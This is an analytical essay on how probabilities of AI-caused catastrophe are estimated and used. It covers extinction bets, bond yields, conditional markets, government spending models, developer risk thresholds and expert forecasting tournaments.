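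He may well care about other things, though. In 2024 he agreed to a similar bet for €10,000, which went to the campaign group PauseAI. He will owe €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He said he wanted to show how seriously he took the danger, and thought that money spent on preventing it now would do far more good than twice as much later. Someone who values a dollar today at $1.50 for that reason would accept even Yudkowsky's terms at a 3% discount rate without expecting any catastrophe.

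The bet is less attractive to someone who just wants to enjoy the money. A person who expects to die soon can already spend their savings, so extra cash may add little to their last years. If they are wrong, they have to repay the debt after the savings are gone. If each dollar repaid hurts 1.5 times as much as a dollar received helps, the break-even probability of catastrophe on Yudkowsky's terms rises from 27% to 51%, at a 3% discount rate.

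This partly answers Caplan's complaint that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. Someone who, like Alexander, puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% thinks there is an 80% chance of having to live with the debt, and someone who hopes to help prevent the catastrophe will want to be solvent if they succeed. But the complaint has some force against people who are nearly certain that the end is close.

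The sceptic also has to worry that the pessimist will default. If Caplan discounts at 3% and is sure that Yudkowsky will pay, he should accept the bet if he thinks extinction is less than 27% likely. If he thinks there is a one in five chance that Yudkowsky won't pay, the limit falls to 8%. For small sums, reputation is probably enough security. For large ones, the sceptic will want collateral, but a pessimist who must set aside $200 to receive $100 has no extra money to spend before the predicted catastrophe.

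People can avoid these problems by betting on something survivable. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that pays Karnofsky $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy by the end of 2044. Caplan will judge whether that has plausibly happened. Both men can expect to be around to settle the bet, but Karnofsky wins whether the change is very good or very bad, so we can't tell from his acceptance how likely he thinks a disaster is.

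### Interest rates

A prepaid bet on extinction is a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if everyone dies. In practice, every loan works this way, so interest rates should depend partly on how likely people think extinction is.

A normal prediction market can't measure the risk of human extinction. A contract that pays $1 in 2040 if humanity survives should be worth the same to traders as a safe government bond that pays $1 in 2040, whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%, because both pay only if humanity survives. The risk affects only how much people will pay today for money in 2040, which interest rates measure.

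Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this idea to look for signs that investors expect either extinction or an economic boom. People who expect to be dead in 20 years have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make them rich, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. Either way, people save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates. Economists call the underlying habit consumption smoothing, and a simple version of the theory gives

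r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

where r is now the market's real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, no risk of extinction and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%.

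The risk of extinction has a much smaller effect on interest rates unless extinction is likely and near. If everyone accepted Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance over a century, and the catastrophe made savings worthless, the rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Hubinger's lower bound of 10% over ten years would add about one point. Christiano's 15% over three years would add about five points to the rate on three-year loans, if a loss of control also made savings worthless.

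When Chow and colleagues first made the argument online in January 2023, the 30-year real rate in the United States was about 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. By the end of March 2026 the rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years. Halperin still considered it normal by historical standards on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said that interest rates were evidence against only the most extreme changes in the near future, and that they would not easily show whether investors expected 5% growth. AI companies were also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which was probably already raising rates.

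Under the formula, a rate of 2.75% is consistent with very different chances of extinction. If people were perfectly patient and expected no growth, the rate would imply a 2.75% chance of extinction every year, or 57% over 30 years. If they expected 1% growth and γ were 2, growth would account for two percentage points of the rate, leaving a 0.75% chance of extinction every year, or 20% over 30 years. If impatience accounted for the remaining 0.75 points, the implied chance of extinction would be zero.

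Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth, and found that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Nobody can run the same test on extinction. Share prices don't help much either, since an AI boom might raise them while the prospect of extinction lowers them.

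### What happened to bond yields

More recent studies make the theory harder to apply. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If each release had made investors expect either a boom or extinction sooner, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner.

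One reading is that the releases reassured investors. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average fall in yields is consistent with a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either an existential disaster or a world so rich that money no longer matters. But it is also consistent with a drop of about 0.05 points in expected growth. They ruled out extreme outcomes as the whole explanation by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices, but the ratio did change for long-dated bonds. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose when developers published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

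Economists have offered several explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Andrews and Farboodi looked for a matching change in the price of insurance against a US default but found no strong pattern. Another possibility is that AI enriches shareholders, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. In a model of this by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

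A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found the opposite effect from a different cause. If people think their share of AI labour will depend on how rich they are when it arrives, they compete to build up wealth beforehand, which could raise one-year interest rates to 10 to 16%. So we can't infer from high rates that anyone expects to die, or from low rates that investors expect little to change.

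Chow and colleagues have qualified their argument too. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version allows that uncertainty about AI may make people save more, which would lower interest rates, and an appendix lists models in which faster growth doesn't raise rates. In some of these models, people save more now because they expect AI to invent goods they will badly want to buy.

Interest rates are still useful evidence against the claim that investors as a whole expect 30% growth or near-certain extinction within a few years. But we can't use them to tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and even a large rise wouldn't show whether investors feared a catastrophe or expected a boom.

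### Conditional markets

Critics who prefer conditional estimates can bet on those as well. A conditional bet returns everyone's stakes if its condition isn't met, just as a conditional forecast goes unscored. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such bets to choose policies, in a system he calls futarchy. Voters would decide what they want, and markets would estimate which policy is most likely to deliver it. A board could similarly compare two markets in the company's future share price, one that counts only if the chief executive is fired and one that counts only if they stay.

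For the reasons above, the outcome for AI would have to be a disaster with survivors. Suppose governments are considering a treaty to slow AI development. Officials have private evidence about the danger, and traders think this evidence is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring.

| | Alarming evidence | Reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of disaster with the treaty | 20% | 2% |
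| Risk of disaster without it | 30% | 4% |

The treaty lowers the risk whether the evidence is alarming or reassuring. But if governments sign, traders will infer that the evidence was probably alarming, so they will put the risk of disaster at 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. If governments don't sign, the evidence was probably reassuring, and the risk is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%. Each price is a correct conditional probability, but anyone who mistook the gap between them for the treaty's effect would think the treaty nearly tripled the risk and would vote against it.

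The blogger Dynomight made this objection in June 2025, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In the notation of causal inference, conditional markets estimate P(A|B), while a government needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if it brings B about. One of Dynomight's examples is a market on the chance of nuclear war if Donald Trump imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of the no-fly zone and what the decision revealed about his mood and the other actions he might take.

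Letting the market make the decision would prevent officials' secrets from influencing it, but Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that the market could still choose badly. Everyone knows that coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The coin with the higher contract price is flipped, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B's contracts. If others discover that B always lands heads, the price will rise and the contracts will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, the price will collapse and buyers will get a refund.

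Bolton Bailey then ran the experiment on Manifold, a prediction market site, and announced that he would reveal the nature of coin B a day before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon pushed B up to about 90%. The article argues that the case was artificial and compares it to gerrymandering, a real problem that few people consider a reason to give up elections.

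In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in the coin markets were badly biased, but says he has discussed the problem since 1999 and that it arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. He would let people with inside information trade and would announce the timing of a decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible decision and include waiting as an option. Choosing at random also removes the bias, because a random choice reveals nothing about the evidence.

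These remedies would work in the treaty example if governments adopted them. If officials traded on their evidence and it was alarming, the prices would move to 20% with the treaty and 30% without it, which is the comparison a government needs. But the officials who knew most would probably have to keep their evidence secret, and governments seem unlikely to decide on an AI treaty by lottery. Dynomight also wants to keep conditional markets, but to treat their prices as cautiously as any other correlation.

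Conditional bets also tie up money that may be returned without any profit. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere gives up $48 by staking $100 for ten years. If the condition has only a 50% chance of being met, the trader needs to expect an unusually large profit when it is met.

### Who would bet with whom

An unconditional bet doesn't have this problem, because no condition can void it. It also doesn't require working out what a policy would cause. These advantages make only a modest case for the unconditional probability, because most people's probabilities are too close together for a prepaid bet on extinction to be practical.

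Suppose Anna's and Ben's totals from the earlier example, 11% and 3.8%, are their probabilities of extinction. Ben pays Anna $100 now, and she repays him later if they survive. Ignoring normal interest, Ben needs at least $100 / 0.962 ≈ $104 to break even on average, and Anna should offer at most $100 / 0.89 ≈ $112. They could agree on $108. But if Ben thinks there is even an 8% chance that Anna won't pay, he needs about $113, which is more than she should offer.

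Anna and Ben would do much better to bet on a political question, such as whether developers will slow down. Anna gives a slowdown a 50% chance and Ben gives it 90%, so Ben could buy a contract from her for 70 cents that pays $1 if it happens. Each would expect to gain 20 cents, and they could settle the bet in a few years, while both are still alive.

Anna and Carla both put the total risk of extinction at 11%, so they have no reason to bet on it. But they disagree about the risk if there is a race, which Anna puts at 20% and Carla at 12%. They could agree that if a race begins, Carla will pay Anna $100, and Anna will repay about $120 if they survive the race.

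## Whether comparing causes and setting budgets needs the number

Governments and charities have to decide whether their money will do more good against AI, pandemics, nuclear war or more ordinary risks such as road deaths. Defenders of catastrophe probabilities say nobody can choose sensibly without putting the risks on one scale. They usually start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years.

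Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use Ord's figures to compare these dangers with everyday ones. They count any event that kills at least five billion people as a global catastrophe. Ord's one in a thousand for nuclear war covers only wars from which humanity never recovers, so they use his estimate of 5% for a full-scale war instead. With 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and assuming the three are independent, the chance of at least one over the century is

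1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A steady risk of that size is about 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe would kill five billion of the world's nine billion people, then over ten years each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

But the ranking depends heavily on which outcome is used. Ord thinks AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's potential, but by Shulman and Thornley's figures it is only twice as likely to cause a global catastrophe. Even that ratio may be too high, because Ord's 10% estimate for AI includes futures in which an AI takes control and keeps people alive.

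### The size of a risk and the value of reducing it

Suppose a programme would remove 1% of the risk that AI kills all 340 million Americans, and the government values each life at $10 million, about what its agencies use. If the risk is 10%, the programme lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. If the risk is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median, the programme saves 13,600 lives on average, worth $136 billion. If the programme cost $500 billion, it would be worth funding under the first estimate but not the second.

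The probability looks decisive here only because the programme removes 1% of the risk, however large the risk is. People who disagree about the size of the risk will often also disagree about how much of it the programme would remove. Erin thinks the risk is 10% because nobody knows how to control superhuman AI, and she doubts that the programme would help much. Farid thinks the risk is 0.4% and comes mostly from careless mistakes, many of which the programme would catch.

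| | Risk without programme | Share removed | Risk with programme | Lives saved on average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 10% | 0.01% | 9.999% | 3,400 | $34 billion |
| Farid | 0.4% | 10% | 0.36% | 136,000 | $1.36 trillion |

Farid should be willing to pay 40 times as much as Erin, although he thinks the danger is 25 times smaller. Similarly, when comparing causes, spending on the smaller risk can do more good. Ord thinks AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but if $10 billion could remove either 1% of the pandemic risk or 0.1% of the AI risk, spending it on pandemics would do over three times as much good.

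The general formula is

benefit = [P(D | no programme) − P(D | programme)] × people at risk × value of a life

where both probabilities have to describe what the programme would cause. The unconditional probability P(D) doesn't appear. For a small programme it is nearly the same as the risk without the programme, so using it does little harm. For a large one the error can be serious. Ben's total of 3.8% already assumes that a slowdown is likely. An official who took it as the risk without one would value a slowdown at no more than 3.8 points, when Ben thinks it is worth 18.

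The level of risk limits how much a programme can be worth, since no programme can remove more risk than there is. If the chance that AI kills everyone were one in a million, removing all of it would be worth only $3.4 billion to the United States. A government confident of that probability could reject a $10 billion programme without asking how well it works.

### Two attempts to set a budget

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package for the United States that includes vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted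 at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost. They consider a reduction of 0.5 points a better estimate, and this would make the benefits about eight times the cost. If the larger reduction is combined with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley don't use their 17% in this calculation. They judge the 0.1 points separately, by imagining a huge set of worlds that all fit the present evidence. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. The level of risk only helps readers decide whether to believe this. If the risk is 1.85% a decade, the package has to remove about a twentieth of it, which seems plausible. Removing 0.5 points would mean eliminating more than a quarter of the risk, which is a much stronger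 claim. If the risk were below about 0.06% a decade, the package could not be worth $400 billion on the cautious assumptions, even if it eliminated the risk entirely. Shulman and Thornley say their estimates needn't be very accurate, because it is often enough that the risks exceed some low value.

The package doesn't divide the money in proportion to the risks either. AI accounts for more than half of the sum of the three estimates but gets at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise. Over 90% goes to biology, where monitoring stations and vaccines are expensive. They can also justify the pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.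 Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because there is no comparable record of past AI disasters.

The risk itself plays a much larger part in the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the observation that someone whose life is worth $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person. He then derives a condition for the best level of spending:

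s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here, s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, δ is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP.

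That is only a first estimate, because the risk and the elasticity both change as spending rises. In the full model, the risk after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The table shows how much of GDP the country should then spend every year for a decade, counting only the people alive now.

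| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |

Doubts about whether the spending works can therefore lower the budget more than cutting the risk in half does. Very effective spending also lowers the budget, because the country needs less of it. With Jones's other baseline values, even the first dollar isn't worth spending if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%.

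The 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction by AI before 2100 fall on either side of that line. If the risk is the same in every decade, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, and optimal spending in the model is zero. The AI experts' 3% is about 0.4% a decade, and optimal spending is between 5 and 6% of GDP, well over a trillion dollars a year. This application is rough because the model has a single danger at the end of the decade, but it shows that the level of risk can greatly affect the budget when people agree about what money can achieve.

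Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, including risks spread evenly between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the simulations. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. But the simulations draw the risk and the effectiveness of spending independently. If spending helps least when AI is most dangerous, as Erin believes, the averages are probably too high.

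Even Jones's model uses δ₀, the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, rather than p(doom), an all-things-considered estimate that allows for whatever spending the speaker expects. In the baseline, the recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, so a forecaster who expected the government to follow Jones's advice would report 0.67%. If the finance minister then used 0.67% as δ₀, the recommendation would fall to about 11.5% of GDP, and the real risk would be higher than the forecaster had said.

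A government also has to compare what the next dollar would achieve against each danger. It can't calculate each cause's budget separately and add them up, because after it has spent 16% of GDP on AI, its citizens are poorer and will find every further dollar harder to give up.

### When a high risk makes prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a greater danger can make prevention less important for anyone who cares mainly about the distant future. He starts with a model of Ord's in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

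If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, including this one. At a risk of 20% that is five centuries, so survival is worth 5v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, and the gain is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If a project removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, it is worth less when the risk is high. If v is the value of a century of human life, lowering the risk by 0.1 points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% a century and only 0.005v when it is 20%, because at 20% a later catastrophe would probably soon wipe out the benefit.

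The result depends on the assumption that the risk never changes. Let q be the risk in every later century, so that survival is worth v/q and the gain from the same project becomes f × r × v / q. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and a project removes a tenth of it. The project is worth 0.1v if later centuries are just as dangerous, but 10v if their risk is 0.2%. Prevention is therefore most valuable when the risk is high now and low later.

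Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall, a view Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He agrees that this could support their case if the danger passed quickly. If the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16v. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, it is worth 0.4v. He doubts that growing wisdom, richer societies' spending on safety or the settlement of space would make humanity safe soon enough. A few colonists on Mars, for example, would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. He doesn't address the possibility that AI itself would end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission for anyone applying his argument to AI.

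His critics reply that nobody can be confident the danger will last. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the future has a modest expected value only if there is almost no chance of getting the risk close to zero. Suppose there is a 99% chance that every later century carries a 20% risk, and a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01%. Surviving this century is then worth 0.99 × 5v + 0.01 × 10,000v, or about 105v, compared with 5v if the 20% risk is certain to last. About 100v of that total comes from the 1% chance of a safer future.

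*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies similar reasoning to two estimates of the yearly extinction risk, 0.1% from the economist Nicholas Stern and a figure at least ten times lower from Yew-Kwang Ng. If Ng's figure is 0.01% and each estimate is equally likely to be right, humanity can expect to last either 1,000 or 10,000 years, an average of 5,500. Averaging the two risks first gives 0.055% a year and an expected survival of only about 1,800 years. A single all-things-considered probability therefore gives the wrong answer here. Anyone who values the distant future needs to know the possible levels of later risk and how likely each one is.

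This does little to weaken the case for the two budgets, because Jones counts only people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley find that about 80% of the life-years their package would save belong to Americans already living. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some measures. High background risk does lower the value of any investment whose benefits come later, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that societies facing a greater danger of extinction therefore have weaker incentives to prevent it. The effect is fairly small over a decade. With a 1% annual chance of extinction, people have about a 90% chance of surviving to enjoy a benefit ten years away.

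### Limits on risk for AI developers

Regulators in other industries often set a maximum risk instead of a budget. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each plant. Ord's estimate of one in ten over a century averages about one in a thousand a year, ten times the British limit. If he is right, AI as a whole would fail such a limit. But the regulator judges one plant at a time, and Ord's figure doesn't measure how much danger any one AI system adds.

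Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest limits that apply to single systems. For example, releasing a system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. They want the increase measured in percentage points, not relative to the existing risk, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If the danger is entirely new, such as an AI escaping human control, the increase equals the risk given that the company deploys the system. In both cases, the estimate is conditional on deployment.

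Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn this into a calculation. For each way of misusing a system, they multiply the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the differences. The total also depends on how the company releases the system. Attackers can copy and modify a model with public weights, but they have to get past monitoring to misuse one that stays on the company's servers.

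In their example, a model able to carry out a complete attack on a corporate network could be at most about 1.5% as exposed to misuse as a publicly available one if the extra expected harm is to stay below $1 billion a year. They chose $1 billion because California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, counts damage above that amount from a single incident as catastrophic. They call their inputs illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a figure for biological weapons.

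Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use such estimates mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, because the estimates are unreliable. Developers do set thresholds based on capabilities, but usually without stating a level of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that these thresholds treat capability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to hold back models with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, a phrase as open to interpretation as Kent's "serious possibility". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a capability threshold still expresses a tolerance for risk, though less openly.

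A limit on how much risk each system may add also has a serious weakness. Suppose five companies are ready to release equally dangerous systems, and the risk of disaster is 10% whether one of them goes ahead or all five do. Each company can correctly say that, given what the others will do, its own release adds no risk. All five stay within the limit, and the public still faces a 10% risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. A regulator with power over all five needs to compare the risk if they all release with the risk if none does.

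In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The July version still requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If an argument about added risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

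A limit also has to account for benefits. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* partly accepts the objection that no risk is worth taking unless something good comes of it. A 0.1% risk might be tolerable for a system that would cure most cancers but not for one that writes advertisements, so a probability alone, conditional or not, can't settle what is acceptable.

### Which decisions need which number

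If a government knows what several projects cost and how much each would reduce the risk of the same disaster, it can choose between them without agreeing on p(doom). So can a company choosing between two safeguards for the same model.

A government also needs scenario weights when a project's value depends on something the government doesn't control. Suppose a safety programme would lower the risk from 20% to 18% in a race and do nothing in a slowdown, and the government would fund it for an expected reduction of at least half a percentage point. Anna gives a race a 50% chance, so she expects the programme to lower the risk by one point and would fund it. Ben gives a race a 10% chance, so he expects a reduction of only 0.2 points and would not fund it. The government wouldn't need their weights if it could wait to see whether a race began, but a programme that takes years to build may have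 to start before anyone knows.

The unconditional probability is most useful to people preparing for a disaster they can't prevent. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments build refuges to help civilisation recover, if citizens are willing to pay for them. A refuge doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe, so planners don't need separate estimates of the risk with and without it. Suppose a refuge would raise the chance of recovery from 20% to 40%. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, the refuge adds two percentage points to humanity's chance of a long future, and if it has a 0.4% chance, the refuge adds 0.08 points. Planners could use a published p(doom) directly, as long as it referred to a disaster that people in a refuge could survive.

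## Whether single numbers expose disagreement or hide it

People who call themselves worried about AI may not find out how much they disagree until they give numbers. But numbers can also hide disagreement, as when Anna and Carla both said 11% for different reasons. In two studies that bear on both claims, the Forecasting Research Institute recorded participants' probabilities and then had the participants spend weeks or months discussing why they differed.

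### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and explain their reasoning. The organisers awarded prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They used reciprocal scoring to grade forecasts for dates after 2030.

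The table gives the median forecasts about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The typical expert thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did. As with Ord's estimates, the ranking of dangers depends on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

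The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

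Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave more mundane explanations. Most of the debate took place in written comments, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Another had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

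The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. So a person's p(doom) probably depends partly on how fragile they think civilisation is in general, and arguments about AI alone won't change that view.

The medians describe the people who took part, who may not be typical of their fields. Commenters pointed out that 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A median also hides the spread within a group. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the individual forecasts, found that some participants, mostly superforecasters, put the risk at exactly zero. The analysis left those answers out of its averages,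 assuming they meant "astronomically low".

Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the best fifth, the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. If this skill indicates good judgement about the distant future, the low numbers deserve more weight. But that top fifth included only five AI experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, as members of a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups' track records don't settle the matter either, because the Forecasting Research Institute later found them about equally accurate on near-term questions.

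### What the gap was about

After the tournament, the organisers surveyed participants on the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. They also asked about "transformative AI", which they defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The table compares respondents' answers with their unconditional forecasts.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference |
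|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 points |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 points |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 points |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 points |

Even when both groups assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median estimate of extinction risk was still six times the superforecasters', so they disagreed about more than whether AGI would arrive by then. Extending the deadline for extinction by a century cut the ratio much further, so the groups also seem to disagree a lot about how soon after AGI extinction would come.

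The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was larger under every condition than in the unconditional estimates. An unconditional estimate includes futures without AGI, where both groups presumably see little danger, and this lowers both groups' numbers. The same answers can therefore support the claim that the groups disagree less once AGI is assumed or the claim that they disagree more. The comparison is rough because the follow-up questions asked about extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it, and fewer than 25 AI experts answered.

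The numbers also made the practical disagreement look larger than it was. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among different risks, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. The only exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters imagined a world that spent nothing on these risks and had $50 billion to allocate. They put nuclear war first and AI second.

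### Sceptics and worried experts

Some readers thought the tournament's superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up study with 22 people, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. The organisers began recruiting this concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

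Every participant forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe had to be either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Ord's. A future in which AI ruled over billions of comfortable people wouldn't count, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to expect an AI takeover of roughly that kind instead.

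| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. An all-things-considered probability should change with such news, but since the news had nothing to do with the sceptics, the small convergence is weak evidence that the debate persuaded anyone.

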